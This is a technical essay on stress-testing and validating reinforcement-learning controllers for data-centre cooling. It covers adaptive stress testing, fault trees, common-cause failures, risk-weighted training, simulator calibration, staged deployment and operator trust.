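Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that breaks a controller. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat this as a reinforcement-learning problem. The controller under test stays fixed, while a second learner chooses the disturbances, which for a cooling plant could be faults, weather and load changes. The second learner's reward is

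- log(probability of the chosen disturbance) at each step
- a bonus at the end if the system has failed
- −*d* at the end if it has not, where *d* measures how far it was from failing

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so with a large enough bonus, the most likely sequence that ends in failure has the highest total. Suppose a chiller trip has a probability of 0.001 and a load jump has a probability of 0.01. Together they score −6.9 − 4.6 = −11.5, while two independent chiller trips score −13.8. If both combinations overheat the servers, the search should return the chiller trip and load jump.

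Lee and colleagues search with a tree of possible sequences. In each round, the software starts at the beginning and repeatedly follows the disturbance with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* · √( ln *N* / *n* )

*Q* is the average total reward so far after that disturbance, *N* is the number of visits to the current point in the tree, *n* is the number of times the software has tried the disturbance there, and *c* sets the amount of exploration. The second term favours disturbances with few trials. The software occasionally adds a new random disturbance to the choices. When it reaches a point outside the tree, it adds that point, completes the run at random and updates the averages along the path. After thousands of rounds, it returns the best sequence found. It needs to control only the simulator's random numbers, so it can test a vendor's software without access to the code.

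Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, which instructs pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The search found failures in 18 of 100 simulated two-aircraft encounters, and few had a single cause. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random sampling found none. The encounters started from positions likely to lead to a near-collision, so 18% is not a real-world failure rate. The other 82 encounters were not necessarily safe, because the search may have missed a failure.

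The results also depend on the probabilities in the simulator. In some failures, a pilot suddenly flew towards the other aircraft. This is even rarer in reality than in the model, which left out the early warnings that pilots receive.

A second version of the search runs two systems through the same events and looks for cases where only one fails. From 2,700 starting encounters, it found 28 sequences in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only the older system failed. A data-centre operator could use the same method to find events in which a learned controller does worse than the fallback rules.

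Warner and colleagues applied adaptive stress testing to their truck by adding errors to its estimate of another vehicle's position. The method caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs, but tended to repeat the same kind of failure. A diffusion model trained on the most dangerous runs caused only nine collisions in 300, but these were more varied and more probable. No braking could have prevented four of the nine, so only five were failures of the planner. Similarly, in cooling, if no setting could have kept the servers within their limit, engineers learn more from the case about the plant's spare capacity than about its controller.

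### Fault trees, failure lists and incident records

Reliability engineers usually start from the equipment. A fault tree begins with an unwanted event, such as the loss of cooling water, and works back to its causes. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all must occur together.

*Data Center Life Cycle Co-Design Optimization* (2026) gives typical figures for a cooling loop with a pump, a variable-speed drive and an isolation valve, which fail on average once every 50,000, 100,000 and 200,000 hours respectively and take eight hours to repair. The loop stops if any of them fails (an OR gate), so it fails about once every 3.3 years and is out of service for an average of 2.5 hours a year. If a second, identical loop can take over, cooling stops only when both loops are out (an AND gate). Multiplying the two loops' probabilities of being out gives about 2.5 seconds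 a year without cooling.

The smallest combinations of faults that cause the unwanted event make a good first list of cases to simulate. An ordinary fault tree does not show how quickly the water warms or whether the controller responds in time, so the simulator has to show both.

Failure mode and effects analysis works in the opposite direction from fault trees, starting with individual components. For each component, engineers list the ways it can fail, the effect of each failure and how staff would notice it. A valve can stick open, stick closed, move too slowly or report the wrong position, which makes four cases. *Reliability Engineering for Data Center Infrastructures* includes both methods among the field's standard techniques.

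Even an automated search depends on what engineers think to include in the simulator. Adaptive stress testing, for example, cannot find a failure caused by a badly drained cooling tower if the simulator has no setting for one. Incident records can supply missing cases, especially human mistakes. Uptime Institute (2026) reports that failure to follow established procedures is still the leading cause of outages due to human error.

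These records also have gaps. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) reports that engineers could not determine the root cause of 29% of network incidents at Facebook's data centres over seven years. Uptime Institute relies partly on news reports and social media, which are unlikely to cover a failure that staff contained in time. Those near misses would be some of the most useful cases for training a controller.

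### When faults share a cause

The figure of 2.5 seconds a year assumes that the two loops fail independently. If just 1% of each loop's downtime comes from events that stop both, such as a power fault or contaminated water, the plant loses both loops for about 90 seconds a year. Adding more loops hardly helps. In a worked example from the course notes *Common Cause Failures* (2005), ten components each fail with a probability of 0.01. The chance that all ten fail is 10⁻²⁰ if they are independent, but 10⁻⁴ if a shared cause with a probability of 10⁻⁴ can make them all fail.

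Nuclear engineers have the best data on such common-cause failures. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, estimate that when a motor-driven pump in a pair fails to start, the other fails from the same cause about 1.07% of the time. For environmental causes, which include extreme temperatures, the figure is 3.47%. Even these data are becoming scarcer. US plants recorded 164 common-cause events in 1997–2001 but only 13 in 2017–2020. Data-centre pumps may also behave differently. The abstract of *Reliability and availability assessment and enhancement of water-cooled multi-chiller cooling systems* reports finding no earlier study that comprehensively measured the reliability of such systems with on-site data.

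Wrongly assuming that failures are independent also distorts the sampling methods. *A Benchmark on Reliability of Complex Discrete Systems* (2017) models a nuclear plant's emergency power supply, in which each of two diesel generators has a 0.002 probability of failing to start. If these failures were independent, the probability of a double failure would be 0.000004, but the benchmark sets the probability of a shared failure at 0.0002, 50 times higher. Importance sampling with the lower figure would give each double failure a fiftieth of its proper weight. Adaptive stress testing would score a double failure at −12.4 instead of −8.5, and might therefore return a less likely event.

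The remedy is to sample the shared cause first, then the faults that follow from it. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes software for defining a common cause that triggers several faults, at once or in sequence. In a data centre, for example, a voltage dip could trip every chiller, and some could then fail to restart. Record heat could be another shared cause, because it reduces the chillers' capacity and may also make them more likely to trip.

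### How much rare cases should count in training

A controller trained with faults at their natural frequency encounters very few of them. *FIRE* (2022) describes this problem for software that places backup copies of computing services on other servers. If server failures are as rare in training as in reality, the software may learn not to place backups because their storage cost appears to outweigh their benefit. The method therefore makes failures more frequent in a simulator and corrects for the increased frequency during learning.

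Without the correction, the controller can become too cautious. Suppose a reserve chiller costs $100 a day to keep running. Another chiller trips on one day in 10,000, which causes $200,000 of damage if there is no reserve. The next table shows the average daily cost that training would assign to each choice.

| What training counts | No reserve | Reserve running |
|---|---|---|
| All days, at their true frequency | $20 | $100 |
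| All days, with a trip on one day in ten | $20,000 | $100 |
| Only the worst 5% of days | $400 | $100 |
| Only the worst 1% of days | $2,000 | $100 |

At the true frequency of trips, the reserve costs more than it saves on average. If the simulator includes a trip on one day in ten and training treats that as the real rate, the controller will run the reserve every day. Weighting the simulated days to match the true frequency removes this bias. Each day with a trip counts 0.001 times and each ordinary day 1.11 times, which brings the cost without a reserve back to $20. The controller still practises responding to trips, because the best response once a chiller has tripped doesn't depend on how rare trips are. The weights mainly affect decisions made beforehand.

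Those decisions depend on an accurate estimate of the frequency. If a shared cause makes trips ten times more common, the average cost without a reserve rises to $200 a day and the reserve becomes worthwhile.

An operator may also want protection against disasters even when the average result is acceptable. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result over a chosen worst share of cases, as in the last two rows of the table. Keramati, Tamkin and colleagues (2019), in *Being Optimistic to Be Conservative*, consider such objectives more suitable than the average for many high-stakes uses. In this example, the reserve is the better choice for any worst share below 20%. The chosen share therefore determines how much to give up for safety, and the operator should choose it openly instead of leaving it to whoever sets up the training.

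*Closing the gap towards end-to-end autonomous vehicle system* (2019) applied CVaR to a driving system. In each batch of examples, the software computed every error but learned only from the largest. The system became safer in rare situations but performed worse in common ones.

CVaR does not solve the shortage of examples by itself. A batch of 1,000 simulated days at natural frequencies has only about a 10% chance of containing a chiller trip, so the worst days in most batches would just be hot ones. Engineers would still have to sample trips more often than they naturally occur and weight them accordingly. Another option is to fit a statistical curve to the extreme results instead of averaging the few available. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) tested this for financial hedging. The resulting policies had smaller errors in extreme scenarios than policies trained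 with ordinary CVaR, with both 50,000 and 400,000 simulated training paths. The method still extrapolates from simulated results, so it cannot account for types of fault that the simulator omits.

Training separate policies for normal and emergency states avoids some of these compromises. The normal policy can concentrate on efficiency, while the emergency policy is trained only on faults, to keep the servers as cool as possible. The system then needs a fault detector to switch between them. If the detector gives a false alarm on 1% of days and a real trip occurs on one day in 10,000, there will be about 100 false alarms for every real trip, so the emergency policy must do little harm when nothing is wrong. ASHRAE's *Data Center Controls Reliability* warns that redundant controllers can make a plant less reliable by adding complexity and more points of failure. A second policy with its own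 detector carries a similar risk.

Like the fallback rules, the emergency policy starts with only the margin that the normal policy leaves it. Engineers can allow for this by starting each emergency training run from a state that the normal policy produces. If the emergency policy fails in many of those runs, the normal policy needs to keep more equipment running or supply colder water. If conventional rules handle emergencies instead, the same test would show whether the learned controller leaves them enough time to respond.

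## Checking a simulator where no plant data exist

Engineers calibrate a simulator on data from normal operation, then use it to study conditions those data don't cover. They can compare its output with plant measurements from an ordinary day, but they have no measurements of a chiller trip in record heat until one happens.

The simulation-to-plant gap is the difference between a controller's performance in a simulator and its performance on the real plant. A controller that cuts cooling energy by 12% in the simulator and by 9% on the plant has a gap of three percentage points. The gap depends on the controller as well as the simulator, because each controller takes the plant through different states. A simulator can be accurate for a controller that stays near past settings and badly wrong for one that moves far from them.

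### What a calibration error measures

Zhang and colleagues give average errors for six measurements in DCVerse's digital twin. The last column of the table applies each error to an illustrative value.

| Measurement | Average error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chilled-water return temperature | 0.50% | 0.09 °C at 18 °C |
| Return air temperature | 0.97% | 0.34 °C at 35 °C |
| Chiller power | 1.11% | 4.4 kW at 400 kW |
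| Heat load on the chillers | 1.58% | 47 kW at 3,000 kW |
| Total cooling-plant power | 1.86% | 11 kW at 600 kW |
| Chilled-water pump power | 2.89% | 1.7 kW at 60 kW |

Errors this small are good evidence that the twin reproduces the plant's energy use and water temperatures under the conditions in the historical data. But the six measurements do not include the temperature of the air entering the servers, which the study limits to 18–27 °C. The paper also does not describe a separate test set, so the twin may have been calibrated and evaluated on the same data.

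Some of the study's results are smaller than these errors. In the twin, the policy that controlled both the air handlers and the chilled-water temperature saved about one percentage point more energy than one that controlled only the air handlers, while the average error in total plant power is 1.86%. Many errors probably affect both policies alike and cancel out in the comparison, but the calibration figures do not show how many.

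Calibration cannot set parameters that matter only in rare states missing from the log, because it works by adjusting parameters until the predictions match the log. If no chiller restarts in the log, changing the simulated restart delay from 5 to 30 minutes leaves every prediction and the calibration error unchanged, so the delay keeps whatever value an engineer first entered. The same is true of the time a valve takes to close after a trip, and of a chiller's maximum capacity if the plant has never reached it.

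### How a policy exploits simulator errors

Training makes such errors more dangerous, because reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns the highest reward in the simulator. If a mistake in the simulator makes a bad action look good, the policy tends to learn that action. Researchers call this model exploitation.

Suppose a plant has a heat load of 1,200 kW, which one chiller can handle, and a loop with 20 tonnes of water. In the simulator, a spare chiller starts the moment the first one trips, so running the spare in advance only wastes energy and the policy learns to leave it off. On the real plant, the spare takes ten minutes to start. After a trip, the water warms by 0.86 °C a minute, from 13 to 21.6 °C, before cooling returns.

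This simulator could still have a very low average error, because the restart delay matters only after a trip. But the policy relies on the wrong delay every day, whenever it leaves the spare off. Engineers can check for this by retesting the finished policy with a different restart delay. If the policy performs well with an instant restart but badly with a ten-minute one, its performance depends on a delay that nobody has measured.

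Kidambi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a policy planned with a model fitted to stored data can perform arbitrarily worse than the best policy if there are no safeguards.

### A performance bound that depends on the largest error

Theory puts a limit on how much a simulator's errors can cost. If the reward at each step lies between −*R* and *R*, a policy's total discounted reward on the plant can fall below its total in the simulator by at most

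2γ*R* · α / (1 − γ)²

plus a term for errors in the starting state. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, α is the model's largest error over all states and actions. The error here is the total variation distance. For any event at the next step, such as the water passing 20 °C, engineers could compare its probability on the plant with its probability in the simulator. The distance is the largest such difference.

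With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the bound is 19.8*R*. The greatest possible total reward is *R*/(1 − γ), or 100*R*, so an error of one part in a thousand could reduce the total reward by about a fifth of that maximum. At α = 0.01 the bound is 198*R*, nearly the full range from the worst possible total, −100*R*, to the best. Because α is a maximum, one badly modelled state with a failed chiller can make it that large even if the simulator is perfect everywhere else. The policy might still do well on the plant, but the bound no longer guarantees it.

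A simulator seldom meets this standard even in normal states. Suppose the water temperature at the next step varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, and the simulator's average is 0.1 °C too low. If both distributions are bell-shaped, the distance is about 0.08, or 80 times the value in the first calculation. The bound supports the general argument that a more accurate model allows stronger guarantees. But the twin's average errors of 0.5–2.9% measure something different from α, so an engineer cannot put them into the formula.

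The original bound by Kidambi and colleagues is less demanding, because α covers only state–action pairs that count as known. Unknown pairs lead to HALT, the artificial state with a permanent penalty. This adds another term to the amount by which the learned policy may fall short of the best one:

2*R* / (1 − γ) · E[ γ^*T* ]

where *T* is the number of steps before the best policy first reaches an unknown pair. If a chiller has already failed and every action is unknown, *T* is zero and the term is 200*R*, which again guarantees nothing. If the failure is a week away, *T* is 2,016 five-minute steps and the term is practically zero. The bound then looks excellent only because discounting gives almost no weight to anything a week ahead. It does not make the servers any safer when the failure comes.

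### The dispute over data-hall simulators

Researchers disagree about whether simulators are good enough to train cooling controllers. Zhan and colleagues argue that airflow and heat in a server room are too complex to simulate accurately at a reasonable cost. They say simulators need delicate calibration and still inevitably differ greatly from the real system, so policies trained in them can hardly ever run a real data centre. They trained on logs instead, and urge other researchers to move away from simulated benchmarks.

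Meta takes the opposite view, that physical equations let a simulator represent situations missing from the records used to fit a data-based model. Its main evidence is a test on the February 2021 winter storm in Texas, when the outdoor temperature fell to −19 °C and stayed below freezing for ten days. Engineers started the simulator from the conditions at midnight on February 7, and for the next 15 days supplied only the outdoor conditions, the server load, and the setpoints for supply-air temperature and airflow. The simulated supply-air temperature differed from the measured one by an average of 0.28 °C, with no drift. On 24 random dates in 2021, the average error was 0.72 °C.

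The storm was a real test of the simulator in a rare state, extreme cold, and the team did not fit the simulated supply temperature to sensor readings. But supply temperature is fairly easy to predict, because control loops hold the air near its setpoint. The simulator received that setpoint as an input, and a model that only repeated it might also have had a small error. The simulator also accurately predicted the signal that controls the mixing of hot and cold air. This is stronger evidence, because the signal ranged from 15% to 100% and had to change with the weather. Meta's account mentions no failed cooling equipment, so it does not show how accurate the simulator would be during such a failure.

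Meta's pilot also counts against the claim that policies trained in simulators rarely work on real plants. However, its policy chose a supply airflow for buildings cooled with outdoor air, while Zhan and colleagues' policy used about 80 inputs to set 22 fan speeds and valve openings together in a room with 11 cooling units. A simulator accurate enough for Meta's task could be too crude for theirs. Zhang and colleagues agree with Meta that physics and calibration are valuable, but they measured their energy savings in the twin, so they cannot measure the gap between the twin and the plant.

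A direct comparison would need two policies for the same room, one trained in a simulator and the other on the room's logs. The policies could control the room on alternate days, as the software and the conventional rules did in the Trane trials. Engineers would also record the simulator's predictions for each policy beforehand and compare them with the results, to measure the gap between the simulator and the room. Zhan and colleagues' testbed would have suited this comparison, but they did not test a simulator-trained controller on it.

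That experiment would answer the question only for normal operation. To answer it for rare states, engineers could stop a cooling unit on a testbed and see which policy kept the servers cooler. The policy trained in the simulator might do better even if the simulator is inaccurate, because the logs contain no failures. It could also do much worse if the simulator's errors had taught it the wrong response.

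### Varying the uncertain parameters

When engineers do not know a parameter, they can vary it between training runs, so that the policy cannot rely on one convenient value. The earlier plant with three chillers and a 3,000 kW load shows how much this can matter. After one chiller trips in record heat, suppose each of the other two can remove somewhere between 900 and 1,200 kW, and the loop holds between 18 and 22 tonnes of water. The time for the water to go from 13 to 20 °C is

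(water mass) · *c* · 7 / (3,000 − 2 × capacity)

The result ranges from 7.3 to 17.9 minutes. A policy trained only on the earlier capacity of 1,100 kW, which gives about 12 minutes, might learn to wait ten minutes for the failed chiller to restart before asking staff to reduce the server load, which would be too late in the worst case. A policy trained across the whole range would ask sooner, but would cause some unnecessary interruptions if the plant has more capacity than feared.

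Each parameter's range has to contain the true value, and parameters that share a cause have to vary together. Record heat weakens both remaining chillers, so drawing their capacities independently would make the worst case, in which both are weak, too rare. Wider ranges also mean the policy has to handle more varied conditions. In the robot study, training with random faults improved average performance but worsened the response to some faults.

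Varying the parameters can also show which measurement would help most. With 20 tonnes of water, the plant has at least ten minutes if each chiller can remove about 1,010 kW or more. An engineer who needs ten minutes therefore needs to know whether the chillers can remove that much heat when the condenser water is hot. The engineer may be able to test this on a mild day by slowing the cooling-tower fans until the water reaching one chiller is as warm as it would be in a heatwave, then measuring that chiller's capacity while the others stand by.

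### Acting on disagreement between models

Changing parameters cannot correct a simulator whose equations omit something important. Engineers can compare several models and treat disagreement as a warning. The models should differ in structure as well as starting values. Models A and B, the two cooling-system models that fit the same log, agree at every load in that log but differ by 100 kW at a load of 700 kW, which is outside it.

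*A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a measure of disagreement between two models based on the average distance between next states drawn at random from each. If the predicted temperatures have a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, even two identical models differ by 0.56 °C on average, so a threshold below that would mark every state as unknown.

The penalty for entering an unknown state also has to suit the reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the simulated run at that point and sets all later rewards to zero. This would fail with the cooling-tower reward in LC-Opt, which is the negative of the power used. Zero would be the best possible score, so the policy would learn to seek out states where the model is unreliable. Adding a constant that keeps all rewards positive avoids this, and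 Zhan and colleagues' reward already includes one.

Once a chiller has failed, the controller can no longer avoid unknown states and must choose among actions with uncertain results. It can pick the action whose worst predicted result is least harmful. Suppose 800 kW of heat is not removed from the same plant's loop after a chiller trips. One model predicts that the chiller will restart in 5 minutes, and another predicts 30. If the controller waits, the water peaks at 15.9 °C in the first model and 30.2 °C in the second. If staff shed 800 kW of server load at once, the water stays near 13 °C in both. The rule therefore favours shedding load, although this interrupts work needlessly if the first model is right.

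Disagreement between the models shows that at least one is wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If the valve on the failed chiller closes in every model, they will all be wrong when the real valve sticks open.

### Comparing simulated failures with measured ones

The best way to check the simulator is to compare its output with measurements from a real failure. Commissioning tests, small testbeds and recorded incidents can all provide these measurements, but few studies make this comparison for cooling failures.

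The clearest example is Cundall's model, which simulated the exact layout of the chilled-water system. It closely matched the tank temperatures in the test of mains power loss described earlier. According to Wild, the simulation also showed that chillers close to the load received warm water sooner than those in the middle of the ring of pipes. The comparison with the test concentrated on the tanks, so it supports that finding less strongly.

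*Characterization of Transient Air Temperatures in a Data Center Following Chiller Failure* adds a simple energy balance to its measurements of two pump failures. In the failure where staff did not intervene, the room kept roughly all its heat, so its heat capacity is easy to estimate. For example, if a 500 kW load warms a room by 12 °C in five minutes, the heat capacity is 500 × 300 / 12 = 12,500 kJ per °C. For the other failure, the calculation also has to include heat leaving the room. Heat capacity cannot be estimated from a log of normal running if the temperature hardly changes.

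Other studies provide parts of what a full comparison needs. Erden, Khalifa and Schmidt, in *A hybrid lumped capacitance-CFD model for the simulation of data center transients*, combined airflow simulation with simple heat-capacity equations to predict server inlet temperatures quickly during sudden changes. *Rack level transient CFD modeling of data center* validated a simulation of changing rack temperatures against experiments, and found that whole-hall models should not ignore these changes. Alissa, Nemati and colleagues, in *Chip to Chiller Experimental Cooling Failure Analysis of Data Centers*, ran a cooling failure across a whole facility to study how the servers and the cooling equipment affect each other. Such measurements could test whether a simulator models this interaction correctly.

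The comparison should include how long each temperature takes to reach its limit. Suppose a simulator predicts that water will warm from 13 °C to its limit of 20 °C in 12 minutes, but the real water takes nine. Staff who planned for 12 minutes would lose a quarter of their time, even though the average temperature error over those nine minutes is less than 1 °C.

Engineers also learn more if they record the prediction before the test. If they adjust the simulator afterwards until it matches, the failure becomes calibration data, and they need another failure to check the adjusted version. If they have measured several failures, they could calibrate on a trip at 50% load and predict one at 80%. An accurate prediction would support using the simulator at nearby loads, but it would be much weaker evidence that the simulator can predict the effects of a power dip that stops all the chillers.

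### Shadow running and staged deployment

Because no single check is enough, operators can introduce a controller in stages. Naug and colleagues set out four for controllers trained in LC-Opt:

1. Train the policy in the simulator and develop guardrails, which are rules that block actions predicted to break temperature or power limits.
2. Test both the policy and the simulator's predictions on a small physical liquid-cooling system.
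3. Run the policy in shadow mode at a real data centre, with the old rules still in control.
4. Let the policy control a non-critical part of the plant under supervision, then extend its control.

Each stage can reveal different mistakes. Guardrails developed in the simulator can share its errors, so the physical system in the second stage is the first independent check. Shadow running can reveal missing sensor data and implausible recommendations, as it did in the hotel trial, but it cannot measure the effects of the policy's actions. If the policy recommends opening a valve to 40% and the old rules open it to 60%, the next reading reflects the 60% opening.

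A failure during shadow running would show the policy's first response. After that, the plant would follow the old rules, so the record would not show whether the policy's own sequence of actions could have kept the servers cool.

Testing a policy on part of a plant shows its real effects, but the rest of the plant can mask its mistakes. When Zhan and colleagues' policy ran four of the 11 cooling units in Room A, PID loops still ran the other seven. Those seven could have made up for a fan that the policy had slowed too far. This protection shrinks as the policy takes over more units, so good results with four do not guarantee good results with all 11.

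Naug and colleagues do not mention deliberate equipment failures in their plan. These tests would fit best in the second stage, where the engineers could stop a pump without endangering a customer's servers. The fallback controller needs the same test, starting from settings the policy has chosen.

### Phaidra's live comparisons

Sudden load jumps are easier to study on a live plant than most rare conditions, because large AI jobs cause them in normal use. Phaidra announced a 75–80% cut in temperature overshoots, based on live comparisons in production on an NVIDIA cluster training language models and a group of CoreWeave's liquid-cooled racks. The company also reports that the delay before the cooling responded fell from minutes to under ten seconds.

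These figures come from a vendor's press release, which does not give the number of load jumps, the temperatures reached or the spread of the results. The improvement is plausible for a controller that acts before the coolant warms. A 75% reduction would cut an 8 °C overshoot under PID control to 2 °C.

The results cover only load jumps, and the release describes no test with a failed pump or a false power reading. A false reading could matter more for this controller than for a PID loop that responds only to coolant temperature. Phaidra also says that steadier temperatures allow operators to supply warmer water and save energy. Warmer water would reduce the margin that protects the servers if the cooling fails.

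### What 2,000 hours without a violation can show

Zhan and colleagues' policy ran for more than 2,000 hours without breaking a limit. Statistics can turn this into an upper limit on the rate of violations. If violations occur independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *t* hours is exp(−λ*t*). This falls to 5% when λ*t* is about 3, so the 95% upper limit is

λ = 3 / *t*

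By the rule of three, if a trial records no violations, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is three divided by the number of hours run. For 2,000 hours, that limit is 0.0015 violations an hour, or about 13 a year. The true rate may be far lower, but the trial cannot rule out 13 a year. Ruling out more than one a year would take three years without a violation, and ruling out more than one in ten years would take 30. An operator could combine hours from several similar rooms, provided that the rooms do not all fail for the same reason.

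The limit is weaker when the policy controls every cooling unit. The two main runs of this kind lasted about 79 hours in total. On their own, they cannot rule out a rate of around 330 violations a year.

The calculation also assumes that the future resembles the trial. If a chiller trips once every two years on average, there is an 89% chance that 2,000 hours will include no trip. A policy that failed after every trip would therefore usually complete the trial without a failure.

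Causing failures deliberately provides this evidence much faster. Suppose engineers cause ten chiller trips on a realistic testbed and the policy keeps the servers within their limits each time. The 95% upper bound on the chance that the policy breaches those limits is then 26% per trip. At one trip every two years, the upper bound is about 0.13 violations a year from trips, a hundredth of the bound from 2,000 hours of ordinary running. The result holds only if the testbed behaves like the plant and the tests cover the loads and weather in which real trips occur.

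### Operators' trust in AI control

Operators have become more sceptical while this evidence accumulated. In the surveys mentioned earlier, the share who trusted AI to make operational decisions fell by 18 percentage points between 2022 and 2024. In IEEE Spectrum, Rose Weinschenk, a research associate at Uptime Institute, describes operators as fairly averse to change and disappointed by earlier technologies that promised too much.

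*Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), which drew responses from more than 800 data-centre owners and operators in April and May, found that expectations of AI's benefits had declined slightly. *Survey Enterprise IT Shifts Off Premises as AI Reshapes Data Centers* (Techstrong IT, 2026) reports that 52% of operators believed that AI improves efficiency, down from 58% a year earlier. The share who believed that it reduces human error fell by 11 percentage points to 40%.

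Trust in AI was highest for analysing sensor data and predicting maintenance needs, and much lower for changing equipment settings by itself. The 2026 figures come from different questions, so they do not show whether trust has recovered since 2024. They also measure opinions about AI in general, so operators might trust a narrowly limited cooling controller more than the figures suggest. But operators who will not let software change a setpoint are unlikely to let researchers stop a chiller for a test.
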